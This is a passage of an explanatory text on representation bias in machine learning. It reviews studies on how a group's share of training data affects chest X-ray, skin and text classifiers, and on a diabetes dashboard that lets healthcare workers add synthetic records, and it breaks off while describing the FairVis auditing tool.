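Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared groups in 117 chest X-ray models, treating patients rather than images as independent observations. The AUC differed significantly by sex in only one of five collections. It did not differ significantly by race in any model at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. At one of those hospitals, however, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the 117 models, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend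 that developers examine each group's threshold before retraining a model, because changing the threshold requires no new images.

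## Why a group's share of the data matters for some groups and not others

The share of women in the training data strongly affected some of the chest X-ray models and barely affected others. Alloula and colleagues tried to explain such differences across many kinds of groups. They propose that a group's share of the training data matters when a model represents the group's members differently from other people with the same label. Developers can measure this difference before they collect more data.

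### How much the effect varies

The researchers used four datasets, each with a yes/no task:

- handwritten digits, coloured red or green (is the digit even?)
- chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR (is there fluid around the lungs?)
- skin images from HAM10000 (is the lesion malignant?)
- online comments from Civil Comments (is the comment toxic?)

Each dataset was split into two groups in several ways, such as by patients' age or by whether a comment mentions religion. One split in each dataset was random, as a check.

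For each division, they took a model already trained on a random sample of the dataset and trained it further, or *fine-tuned* it, on 11 sets of equal size. One group's share rose from 0% in the first set to 100% in the last, in steps of ten percentage points. Three starting models and three random draws of data gave nine runs per set.

The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's performance as its allocation rose, then averaged the two groups' slopes. The table shows the estimated gain in a group's balanced accuracy, in percentage points, as its allocation went from 0% to 100%. They did this once while retraining the whole network and once while retraining only its last layer, which turns the network's internal representation into a prediction.

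| Dataset | Division | Whole network | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| X-rays | Random | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Skin images | Source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin images | Location of the lesion | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Skin images | Under or over 50 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Skin images | Random | −1.0 | −0.1 |
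| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Mentions race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Comments | Before or after 2017 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Random | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Alloula and colleagues found that the X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. The skin model, however, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

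The random divisions should have slopes of zero, because two random halves of a dataset are alike. But when the whole network was retrained, their slopes reached −1.0 for skin images and 0.8 for comments, so noise alone could explain a slope of about one point in those datasets.

The effect of a group's share on loss was also not linear. It was about twice as steep between 0% and 10%, and between 90% and 100%, as over the full range, so a group's first few records tend to help it most.

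### Three explanations that fail

Allocation might matter most for groups that were rare in the model's earlier training, or for groups on which the model initially performed badly. It might instead matter most for groups with a lopsided mix of positive and negative examples, because adding their records changes the mix in the whole training set. The researchers compared each of these factors with the effect of allocation on a group's loss.

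A group's rarity did not correlate significantly with the effect in any of the three real datasets. Groups with low initial accuracy gained more in the comments data (correlation 0.93) and somewhat more in the X-rays (0.52), but not in the skin images (0.06). Class imbalance correlated very strongly with the effect in the comments data (0.95 in absolute value) and hardly at all in the other two datasets.

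None of the three explanations works everywhere, but two work very well for the comments, where several possible causes coincide. Comments that mention sexual orientation are the rarest group, at 3% of the data, and have the steepest slope. They are also more often toxic, at 26% compared with 11% of the others. When the whole network is retrained, the slopes for the five non-random divisions follow the size of the smaller group exactly, with rarer groups gaining more. The comments therefore can't show whether rarity, class imbalance or something else is responsible.

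### What latent separation means

Before making a prediction, a neural network converts each input into a list of numbers (1,024 in the X-ray model). These numbers are the coordinates of a point in the latent space, which the network's last layer divides into a positive and a negative region. *Latent separation* is how far apart two groups' points are among examples with the same label. If women and men with fluid around their lungs occupy the same part of the space, training on an image of either sex has the same effect on the last layer.

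An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly argues that under-representing a group need not harm it if measurements relate to the outcome in the same way in both groups. If the relationships differ, a flexible model could still learn both, but in practice training tends to favour the majority. A larger group has more influence on training, as *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) also notes, but this makes little difference when both groups' data push the model in the same direction.

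Earlier work used a related measure, subgroup separability, which is how easily a model can identify a patient's group from a medical image. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) found that it affects how much biased data harms performance. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports AUCs for identifying the group between 0.642 and 0.986 across 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic. Latent separation instead depends on what information a particular model retains. For example, a model that has learned to recognise even numbers may ignore whether a digit is red or green, even though the colour is easy to see.

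Alloula and colleagues measure separation by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. To calculate it, one sorts each group's values into bins, finds the share of each group's values in each bin, adds up the absolute differences between the two groups' shares, and halves the total.

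Suppose a model reduces each X-ray to a single number, and patients with the disease are distributed as follows.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Men | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. If the last layer flags only high values, it flags 50% of the women and 60% of the men, a difference of 10 percentage points. No other rule based on these three ranges produces a larger difference.

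For example, in a small network trained to tell even coloured digits from odd ones, the distance between digits below five and the rest was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. The distance between red and green digits was close to that between random groups. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their allocation fell, but the allocation of red and green digits made almost no difference. The usual explanations could not have predicted this difference, because the division by value and the division by colour both had equal group sizes, equal shares of even digits and equal initial accuracy.

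### Why overlapping groups limit the effect

Alloula and colleagues prove a limit on how much a group's accuracy can differ between two models that were fine-tuned with different allocations. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then:

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Both changes are absolute values, and accuracy means balanced accuracy. The proof has three steps, which the example of women and men can illustrate.

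1. All patients with the disease are a mixture of women and men. The women's distribution is therefore no further from that of the mixture than from the men's, so it lies within ε of the mixture.
2. The last layer marks out a region of the latent space as positive. The share of ill women it catches is the probability that their points fall in that region, which is within ε of the share it catches among all ill patients. The same reasoning applies to healthy patients, so accuracy on women is within ε of overall accuracy.
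3. This is true of both models. Going from one to the other, accuracy on women can change by at most ε for each model, plus any change in overall accuracy.

In the three real datasets, overall accuracy barely changed with allocation (the standard deviation was at most 0.2 percentage points), so the limit depends mainly on ε. The limit is loose, since a distance of 0.1 still allows a group's accuracy to change by 20 points, more than any effect in the table of slopes. It is loosest for large groups, because the first step allows for a difference of ε whatever the group's size. If women make up a fraction π of the ill patients in the test data, their distribution differs from the mixture of women and men by (1 − π) times the distance between the women's and men's distributions. When that distance is ε, the difference is 0.9ε if women are 10% of these patients and 0.1ε if they are 90%.

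The proof assumes that both models use the same representations, so that only the last layer changes, and that the test data stays the same. The researchers also assume that changing the allocation leaves the share of positives unchanged, both overall and within each group. The proof's three steps don't need this last assumption. They would hold for any two last layers, however their training data differed, so the theorem limits how differently any last layer can treat two overlapping groups.

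A large distance also doesn't guarantee a large effect, even though a small distance guarantees a small one, because a model could handle two separate clusters of points equally well after training on one of them. Experiments are needed to show whether greater separation goes with a greater effect.

### Evidence from real datasets

In all three real datasets, divisions with greater latent separation had significantly steeper slopes for loss. This held whether the researchers retrained only the last layer, retrained the whole network or trained models from scratch. Slopes were roughly ten times steeper in models trained from scratch than in those with only the last layer retrained. Two other measures of distance gave similar results.

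However, each correlation is based on five to 11 divisions, and the comments data has the overlapping causes described above. When only the last layer changed, allocation often affected loss but not accuracy. For comments that mention sexual orientation, loss fell by 0.026 as their allocation rose from 0% to 100%, but balanced accuracy stayed the same. Loss can fall without any change in accuracy if the model becomes more confident in answers that were already right.

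The distances are also hard to estimate. The researchers compress the representations to fewer dimensions, sort the values in each dimension into 50 bins, and average the distances over the dimensions. In small groups, the bin counts differ by chance, which makes the groups look further apart than they are. The skin test set had only 175 malignant lesions. If these were spread evenly over the 50 bins, splitting them at random into two halves would give an expected distance of about 0.4, even though the halves did not really differ. Every division of the skin images, including the random one, had a distance above 0.25, so the theorem allowed changes of more than 50 points.

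Averaging over dimensions, by contrast, can understate the ε in the theorem, because the distance between two groups in the whole space is at least as large as in any single dimension. The measured distances are more useful for ranking divisions of similar size than for calculating a guaranteed limit.

### Forcing the groups together

A correlation doesn't show that separation causes the effect, so Alloula and colleagues tried to reduce the separation directly. When they first trained the X-ray model, they added a penalty for any distance between the average representations of frontal and side views with the same label. They then fine-tuned the model with different allocations, as before.

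Across five divisions of the X-rays that started far apart, the average distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87. The average gain in accuracy from a higher allocation fell from 1 percentage point to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%.

This result supports the hypothesis, but the drop in overall accuracy allows another explanation. A model that has lost useful information may benefit less from additional training data, whichever group it comes from. The theorem doesn't explain the result, since at a distance of 0.87 it places no limit on the change in accuracy.

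### A test on two radiology models

Hospitals increasingly start from a large model that someone else has trained, so the researchers tested their approach on two such models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. They used the models to convert MIMIC-CXR images into representations, measured the distances between groups, and trained a single classification layer on 16,000 images.

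Groups defined by how the X-ray was taken were the most separated, followed by those defined by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers therefore predicted that balancing the type of view or procedure would matter most. Training on an equal split of the two types raised average accuracy by over 2 percentage points in CheXagent and over 3 in RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, compared with training on one type alone. Balancing by sex or race had little effect. Correlations between how separated the groups were and the effect of changing their shares of the training data ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

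Frontal and side views show the lungs very differently, so a model probably needs different features to find fluid in each. This may be why the views stayed far apart in the X-ray model whatever the allocation. A hospital that already has some images of each view would probably gain less than the full 2 or 3 points, because that gain was measured against a training set with no images of one view.

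The researchers acknowledge that most of the effects they found were modest. They studied only yes/no tasks and divisions of patients into two groups, and they kept the total number of records fixed by replacing one group's records with the other's. They also caution that a flat slope for white and non-white patients doesn't mean ethnicity is irrelevant to data collection, because "non-white" combines groups that may differ from each other. A developer could easily misuse such a result to justify neglecting a group that the study never examined separately.

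The choice of groups also affects how well remedies work. An earlier paper by the same team, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), found that with some groupings, methods for reducing bias did worse than using no method. A gap between two groups was not enough reason to use them in the remedy.

### Removing a group from other kinds of model

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about under-representation with a wider range of models. The study built on the Turin studies of balance indices but left the test set unaltered, so groups made rare in training did not become rare in testing too. It removed up to 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data in five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets.

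Under-representation led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Label bias, created by changing positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group, could do much more harm, especially when other variables revealed who belonged to the group.

### When balancing does help

An influential earlier study, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared simple balancing with more complex methods on four standard datasets, measuring accuracy on whichever group fared worst. One simple method randomly discards records until every group is the size of the smallest. One complex method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), keeps shifting weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss.

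| Dataset and task | Ordinary training | Groups cut to equal size | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond hair | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds: type of bird | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI: relation between sentences | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Cutting the groups to equal size discarded more than 95% of the records in the first three datasets. Accuracy on the worst-off group rose even though the smallest group gained no records. A learning curve based on the number of examples would have predicted a drop in accuracy.

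A group's share of the data mattered in this study because each group was a combination of an attribute and the correct answer. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A model can do well on average by treating signs of a male face as evidence against blond hair, but it then fails on blond men. When all four combinations of sex and hair color are the same size, half of each sex is blond, so sex no longer helps the model predict hair color.

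Alloula and colleagues mostly changed a group's share of the data without trying to change how often its members had a positive label. Idrissi and colleagues removed a shortcut, the link between group and outcome, which can exist even in a set of photographs that is half women and half men. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different interventions. A developer may need to break that link even when balancing the groups' shares would have no effect.

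Balancing helped less in MultiNLI, where the shortcut was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Idrissi and colleagues suggest that too few sentences contain these words for the shortcut to dominate, so removing it didn't make up for the lost data. The choice of model settings mattered more than balancing. When the team chose settings by average accuracy instead of accuracy on the worst-off group, the equal-size method lost 10.4 points, about twice what it had gained.

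Later work mostly supports balancing but finds that the method matters. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), methods designed to help the worst-off group did no better than simple balancing. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) balanced the classes by repeating records from the smaller classes or giving them more weight. Accuracy on the worst-off group could then collapse during long training, probably because the model memorises the few records it sees repeatedly. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found the same problem when balancing groups, but retraining only the last layer on group-balanced data still brought consistent gains.

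Extra weight can also fail to help. Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues studied skin images in which bandages were common on benign lesions but rare on malignant ones (*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, 2023). Giving every group equal weight raised accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages from 55.6% to 59.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Retraining the last layer on a separate, balanced set of images raised accuracy to 86.5%.

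They also tested a method that gives extra weight to images an ordinary model gets wrong. The idea was that these images would come from the rare group, but only about 1% to 3% of the images it selected did. Most were probably hard to classify for other reasons, so poor performance was again an unreliable sign that a group was rare.

### Groups with a harder task

Equal shares may also be the wrong target when the task is harder for one group. *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (Claucich, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) defines a harder group as one on which a model does worse after training on equal numbers from each group. The researchers began with artificial data on women and men and made the task harder for women by randomly flipping some of the women's labels. With no flipped labels, equal shares gave the smallest accuracy gap between the groups. As the share of flipped labels rose, the training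 set that gave the smallest gap contained a larger share of women, and it also gave the highest overall accuracy.

Adding records from a group should help when the group's labels contain random errors, because those errors tend to cancel out as examples accumulate. More records would not reduce error caused by a missing variable.

The researchers then tested two real datasets, after equalising the number of positives and negatives for each sex so that the hair colour shortcut in CelebA could not affect the result. Men were the harder group in CelebA, and training on 80% men reduced the gap by 3.4 percentage points compared with equal shares, while overall accuracy rose slightly. In CheXpert, women were slightly harder, and the best mix was 60% women. The researchers appear to have picked these mixes after comparing several, which would tend to exaggerate the benefit.

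Claucich and colleagues acknowledge that a gap after balanced training may have causes other than difficulty. For example, one group's records might be less varied, so the model learns less from the same number of them. Adding more records of the same kind would then do little for that group, but adding a smaller number of more varied ones could help.

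## A diabetes dashboard that shows representation and accuracy together

Doctors and nurses often know things about a group of patients that a count of records doesn't show, such as which combinations of test results are common or implausible. But few can write code to audit a training set. In 2024, Bhattacharya and colleagues designed a dashboard that shows healthcare workers which patients a training set lacks and how accurate the model is for those patients. Healthcare workers can also use it to add synthetic records to fill the gaps. *Explanatory Debiasing*, a 2025 paper by Bhattacharya, Stumpf, De Croon and Verbert, describes the working version and a study in which 35 healthcare workers used it.

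The dashboard's model predicts the onset of type 2 diabetes. Its dataset has 4,303 patient records and 17 predictor variables, including age, sex, body mass index (BMI), blood sugar, cholesterol, smoking and family history of diabetes. The model combines many small decision trees and has an accuracy of 93%.

### From the whole dataset to one sub-category

The screen leads from general figures to specific ones:

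1. An overview gives the model's accuracy, the number of training records and the predictor variables.
2. Two scores describe the whole dataset. The overall representation rate reflects how evenly the sub-categories share the records, and the overall *coverage rate* reflects how far they meet the coverage threshold.
3. Each predictor variable has its own pair of scores, so a user can see which variables are weakest.
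4. When the user selects a variable, a chart shows how many records each of its sub-categories has.
5. The user also sees the model's accuracy for each sub-category, separately for patients with and without diabetes.
6. A panel called "Quick Insights" names the sub-categories where the representation rate, coverage rate and accuracy are notably low.

Splitting accuracy by outcome is a good choice. Accuracy is the true positive rate for patients with diabetes, and 100% minus the false positive rate for patients without it. The invented hospital's model looked less accurate on severe cases only because more of those patients returned, and a split by outcome would have made that clear. The split would also expose a model that rarely predicts diabetes, since its accuracy on patients with diabetes would be close to zero.

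The "Quick Insights" panel combines scarcity with error, which helps because scarcity alone often predicts error poorly. But a group with plenty of records and low accuracy, such as women with pneumothorax in the NIH chest X-rays, would not stand out, because the panel highlights low scores on all three measures. A user could still find such a group by going through the variables one at a time.

The paper doesn't describe any margins of error on the screen, so the model could look less accurate for a small sub-category just by chance. If a sub-category has 20 test records and the model's true accuracy is 93% for everyone, there is a 16% chance that it will get three or more of them wrong, which the dashboard would show as an accuracy of 85% or less.

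### How the overall scores might work

A single score for a variable, or for all 17 variables, has to combine the representation rates of many sub-categories. *Explanatory Debiasing* gives no formula for this. It also doesn't explain how the coverage threshold, a number of records, becomes a rate, or specify which threshold the diabetes dashboard uses.

Different formulas can give very different scores for the same data. The table shows some possible scores for severity in the hospital's data, which has 500 mild, 150 moderate and 250 severe cases. The coverage threshold is 200.

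| Possible score for severity | Result |
|---|---|
| Representation: average of the three rates | 0.60 |
| Representation: lowest of the three rates | 0.30 |
| Coverage: share of sub-categories that meet the threshold | 67% |
| Coverage: share of records in those sub-categories | 83% |
| Coverage: average progress towards the threshold, up to 100% | 92% |

The formula also determines which actions improve the score. If coverage is the share of sub-categories that meet the threshold, adding 49 moderate patients leaves the score at 67%, and adding a 50th raises it to 100%. If coverage is the average progress toward the threshold, the first 49 patients raise the score almost to 100%.

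An average over many variables can hide where an improvement came from. If the overall representation rate is a plain average over 17 variables, a rise of 4 points could mean that every variable improved by 4 points, or that one improved by 68 points and the rest didn't change.

Users could explore only one variable at a time, and the scores also appear to treat each variable separately. Users would therefore miss the hospital's shortage of severely ill patients under 40.

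### What five healthcare experts changed

The researchers tested the early design with five healthcare experts at the University of Maribor in Slovenia, each with more than four years of experience. In individual sessions of about half an hour, the experts thought aloud about the design and suggested changes.

The researchers had planned one view for exploring variables and another for choosing which synthetic records to generate. They took this layout from the system used in *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), which studied how different types of explanation help experts improve a model. Most of the five experts wanted everything in one view so they would have less to keep in mind. The sessions also led the researchers to add tooltips explaining each part of the screen and clear warnings about biased subgroups and their effect on the model.

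Five people can reveal where a design is confusing, but the researchers didn't measure whether users found more problems with the single view than with two views.

### Generating and correcting synthetic patients

Collecting more real patients is often impractical, so the dashboard offers synthetic ones. It uses CTGAN, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One generates records, and the other tries to tell them apart from real ones. A user works through four steps:

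1. The user chooses variables, value ranges and a number of records. An example from the 2024 design is 50 diabetic patients aged 50 to 60 with high cholesterol and high blood pressure.
2. CTGAN generates the records. The dashboard warns users who ask for far more records than a very small group can support.
3. The user filters the new records, then corrects or deletes those that look wrong. The dashboard shows the model's prediction for each record and its confidence, and the user can change a value to see how the prediction changes.
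4. Before retraining, the dashboard warns that the user's choices may have introduced new biases. The user can undo changes, start again or retrain the model anyway.

Unsupervised generators can produce patients that a healthcare worker would immediately recognize as impossible, such as someone with a high obesity level and a BMI below 18, which is underweight.

Choosing several variables at once matters because each new record also belongs to a sub-category of every other variable. Suppose the hospital generates records for 350 moderately ill patients to match its 500 mild ones. If their ages are distributed like those of its real moderately ill patients, about 226 of them will be between 40 and 80, which is already the largest age band. The hospital could instead generate 175 of these records for patients under 40 and 175 for patients over 80.

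| | Before | 350 records, any age | 350 records, youngest and oldest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rate, moderate cases | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Representation rate, under 40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Representation rate, over 80 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Severely ill patients under 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Limiting the ages greatly improves the scores, but the hospital still has only two severely ill patients under 40. It has also generated 175 synthetic records of young, moderately ill patients from only 28 real ones.

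The main weakness of synthetic records as a remedy is that the generator learns about a scarce group from the same few records as the model, so it may have little to add. However, *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness* (Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues, 2025) reports that synthetic health data can make models fairer. Experts who correct the records may also add information the original data lacked, drawn from their knowledge of other patients.

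Showing the model's confidence could mislead users, however. The design treats low confidence as a sign of a faulty record, but a model is also likely to have low confidence for patients who are rare in its training data. Some of these records may therefore be realistic examples that it needs for training. If users delete them, or edit them until the model's confidence rises, the remaining data will mostly cover the kinds of patients that were already well represented.

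### The study with 35 healthcare workers

The researchers recruited 12 physicians, 12 nurses and 11 other healthcare workers, such as paramedics and medical researchers, through the online study-recruitment platform Prolific. After watching tutorial videos, participants had up to 30 minutes to look for under-represented sub-categories, generate and correct synthetic records, and retrain the model. They could retrain it several times. The researchers told them to raise both representation scores as far as they could without lowering accuracy or data quality.

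Of the 35 participants, 31 raised the representation scores, with average increases of about 4% for the representation rate and 6% for the coverage rate. No one lowered either score. Accuracy rose for 24 participants, by 2.1% on average, and stayed the same for the other 11.

These results show that healthcare workers can use the dashboard to do what the researchers asked. The increases in the representation scores are unsurprising, because adding records to small sub-categories raises them almost by definition. Participants could also see their results after retraining and try again, which makes the absence of failures less impressive.

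The gain in accuracy is more interesting, because generating records doesn't guarantee it. The gain was statistically significant, but the significance test used participants as the sample. The result therefore shows that other healthcare workers would probably achieve a similar gain on the same test records. It doesn't show how large the gain would be on new patients, especially if participants tried several versions of the model and kept the most accurate one.

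### The comparison with an automated baseline

The researchers also built an automated baseline, which searched for generator settings that maximised the two representation scores. It reached 93.8% accuracy, 0.86% above the original model. *Explanatory Debiasing* reports that participants beat the baseline by an average of 1.3%.

That figure seems to apply only to the 24 participants who raised accuracy. Across all 35, the average gain was 2.1 × 24/35 = 1.4 percentage points, for an accuracy of about 94.4%. That is about 0.6 points above the baseline, and the 11 participants who left accuracy unchanged finished below it.

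The baseline was designed only to achieve high representation scores, while participants also tried to protect accuracy. An automated method that also accounted for accuracy might have matched or beaten the participants. Still, the comparison suggests that raising representation scores alone is not the best way to improve a model.

Participants who raised accuracy made over 28% more corrections to diagnostic measures, such as blood sugar, than those who didn't. Both groups made about the same number of corrections overall. The researchers conclude that the generator made more mistakes in diagnostic measures and that correcting them improved the model. This is plausible, but the participants chose what to edit, so those who focused on diagnostic measures may also have differed in other ways.

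### Whether accuracy improved for the scarce groups

The dashboard is meant to help the groups that a model serves badly, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for any subgroup after the task. Overall accuracy can't show whether a gap closed. For example, if a model is 84% accurate on a scarce group that makes up 10% of patients and 94% accurate on everyone else, its overall accuracy is 93%, the same as if it were 93% accurate on both groups.

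| | Scarce group | Everyone else | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84% | 94% | 93.0% | 10 points |
| After, if the gap narrows | 93% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 2.3 points |
| After, if the gap widens | 78% | 97% | 95.1% | 19 points |

Both outcomes are consistent with the average gain of 2.1 points among participants who raised accuracy. The researchers could probably have told them apart, since the dashboard already calculates accuracy for each sub-category.

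The paper reports a correlation of 0.35 between a participant's final accuracy and each of the two representation scores. A correlation of this size is usually considered weak to moderate. With 35 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.61, so the true correlation could be close to zero. The paper calls the correlation strong and takes it to mean that participants who improved the model also greatly reduced representation bias.

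The correlation also compares participants rather than groups of patients. A careful participant might have raised the representation scores by adding records and raised accuracy by correcting diagnostic measures, without either improvement causing the other. To test whether better representation reduced error, the researchers would have needed to vary how many records participants added while keeping record quality the same.

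Participants trusted the model more after the task, by about 7% on average. Trust rose significantly among the nine people with more than five years' experience of treating diabetic patients. Among the 15 least experienced participants, the sign of the paper's test result shows that trust fell on average. A two-sided test of that fall gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Without accuracy figures for each subgroup, we can't tell whether the model deserved more trust.

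### Which participants raised the scores most

Physicians achieved higher representation rates than nurses and the other workers. Based on the paper's test results, a randomly chosen physician would score above a randomly chosen nurse about 79% of the time, and above one of the other workers about 88% of the time. Coverage rates did not differ significantly by profession.

The researchers attribute the physicians' success to their broad medical knowledge. Physicians divided their attention almost equally among all types of variables, while nurses paid less attention to diagnostic measures and the other workers paid less to lifestyle. Another possible explanation is the scoring method. If the overall score averages the rates of all the variables, working on every type could raise it more than concentrating on a few.

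The nine most experienced participants also did better on both scores. On the representation rate, one of them would outscore someone with three to five years' experience about 87% of the time, and someone with less experience about 90% of the time. The researchers found no notable differences between the groups in how many times they generated data or which types of variables they chose. The paper doesn't separate the effect of profession from that of experience, so part of the physicians' advantage could come from more years of practice.

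Participants who understood representation bias better tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.54 for the representation rate and 0.44 for the coverage rate. However, the researchers measured understanding after the task, so people may have understood the concept better because the task had gone well. The paper's comparison of participants with high and low understanding also contains an error. It reports a test statistic of 2,330.5, but the maximum for groups of 19 and five is 95.

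Physicians achieved higher representation rates, but final accuracy did not differ significantly by profession, experience or understanding. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is more evidence that representation scores are an unreliable guide to a model's performance.

The researchers relied on Prolific's background checks and a screening questionnaire about diabetes, and did not check participants' credentials by hand. This matters most when comparing professions, because a few people with the wrong job title could noticeably change the average of a group of 11 or 12.

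### Why data quality fell

The dashboard also gives the training data a quality score, which weights five problems equally: outliers, redundant records, correlated variables, skewed variables and class imbalance. The score doesn't include representation.

The average quality score fell significantly after the task, although participants were supposed to protect it. Having fewer outliers raised the score, but stronger correlations between variables lowered it. The researchers think these correlations made the data more realistic, because conditions such as a high BMI and high blood pressure often occur together in real patients. Experts may have restored links that the original data didn't capture.

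The correlations could also come from the way participants chose new records. In the hospital example, 14% of patients under 40 were moderately ill before the hospital generated any records. After it asked for 175 moderately ill patients in that age band, the figure rose to 54%. The data would then contain a relationship between age and severity that does not exist among real patients, and a model could learn it.

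Experts may also have made unusual patients look more typical. One participant corrected records that combined a very low BMI with very high blood pressure, because patients with a low BMI generally have low blood pressure. But some thin people have high blood pressure, and removing them from the data would make a rare group rarer. It would also reduce outliers and strengthen correlations, which is the pattern the researchers found.

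The risk increases when experts' experience is with a different population from the one in the data. The dataset comes from a study of Chinese adults, who tend to develop type 2 diabetes at a lower BMI than people of European descent. One participant described a BMI above 30 as typical of patients with diabetes. Someone who edited the records to fit that description could easily replace realistic values with unrealistic ones.

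### Many synthetic records from a few real ones

The synthetic records were worse when participants generated many of them from a small group. When the researchers tested the original model on the uncorrected synthetic data, accuracy was lower if participants had requested more new records than the group already had, and it fell further as the ratio of real to new records shrank. These datasets also contained many outliers and abnormal values, which took more work to correct.

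The original model would probably do worse on a scarce group even if every generated record were realistic, so low accuracy on generated data doesn't by itself prove that the records are faulty. But the abnormal values support the researchers' view that the generator was at least partly responsible, and one participant described having to fix measurements that were inconsistent with each other.

This conflicts with the instruction to maximise the scores. The sub-categories with the lowest representation rates have the most room for improvement but the fewest real records for the generator to learn from. For example, raising a sub-category from 20 records to 500 means generating 24 synthetic records for every real one.

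The dashboard warned users about this but set no limit, and some participants generated more than 50,000 records. Adding 50,000 synthetic records to the original 4,303 would leave real patients as only 8% of the data. The researchers recommend a strict upper limit, partly because such large datasets slowed the dashboard and could crash it. They also found that its filters were inadequate for finding faulty records among so many.

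### Comparing ways to edit the data

All 35 participants used the same dashboard, so the study can't show which parts of it helped. They might have done just as well with a plain table of counts and accuracy, or with only the "Quick Insights" panel. Testing this would require giving participants different screens and comparing how many poorly served groups they found.

A later study, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), did compare two designs, although for a different task. The study gave 74 healthcare workers, randomly divided into two equal groups, ten minutes to improve another diabetes model. One group edited the training data by hand, choosing which variables to keep and setting upper and lower limits on their values. The other group chose which of an algorithm's suggested corrections to apply.

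Accuracy rose for 84% of the people who edited by hand and 67% of those who used automated corrections. Changes in trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. The accuracy difference is better evidence that direct control helps experts improve a model, because the researchers assigned people to the designs at random.

The study did not measure representation, however, and manual editing could make it worse. Setting a limit on a variable removes every patient outside that limit, so a user who excluded very high BMI values could raise overall accuracy while leaving the model with no examples of severely obese patients. The training data included only women, so the study also couldn't show whether either approach affects gaps between women and men.

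### What participants wanted changed

Participants found the task somewhat demanding and frustrating, partly because they could explore only one variable at a time. They wanted an overview of how well the model served specific patient groups, and a way to compare related variables, such as BMI and family history, side by side. Several suggested a chatbot or search tool that would let a user describe a group of patients and see how much representation bias affected that group.

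This would address the dashboard's inability to show gaps in combinations of variables. But users of a search tool would still have to think of the right group, and few would think to ask about widowed Hispanics in the COMPAS data. Tools that rank combinations by error can point users to such groups. In the study with 74 healthcare workers, Bhattacharya and colleagues still listed a chatbot as future work. They also suggested putting the explanations and the editing controls on one screen, as most of the Maribor experts had wanted.

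Some participants wanted help checking synthetic records, such as an algorithm that flags suspicious values or a summary of likely errors. This seems especially useful for people who generate thousands of records, since no one can check them all in 30 minutes.

Participants also objected to the goal of equal balance. One argued that it is unrealistic to expect every sub-category to be balanced, and that users should be able to choose which ones matter. For the rest, the participant thought some data from every patient group was enough. In effect, this participant preferred a coverage threshold to equal shares, at least for the less important variables.

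The suggestion makes medical sense because a model may need many examples of each blood sugar range but far fewer for each level of alcohol consumption. If the overall score weights all variables equally, balancing one raises it as much as balancing the other. Experts could fix this by setting the weights, but they could also leave out a group whose importance they underestimate. Showing accuracy for every sub-category, including those with a low weight, would give them a chance to notice the mistake.

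## Ranking subgroups by error in FairVis, and how to present the results

The diabetes dashboard mostly leads users to groups with few records, whereas FairVis, a tool for auditing models, ranks subgroups by how badly a model performs on them. The user then looks at a group's size and make-up for a possible explanation. Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (*FAIRVIS*, 2019) designed the tool mainly to find intersectional subgroups. A user loads a table of records with the true outcomes and the model's yes/no predictions.

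### How FairVis proposes subgroups

Users can define subgroups themselves by selecting variables or values. Selecting sex and race, for example, produces every combination of the two. FairVis also suggests groups that users may not have thought of, in four steps:

1. It turns each value of each variable into a separate yes/no column, so that every record becomes a list of ones and zeros.
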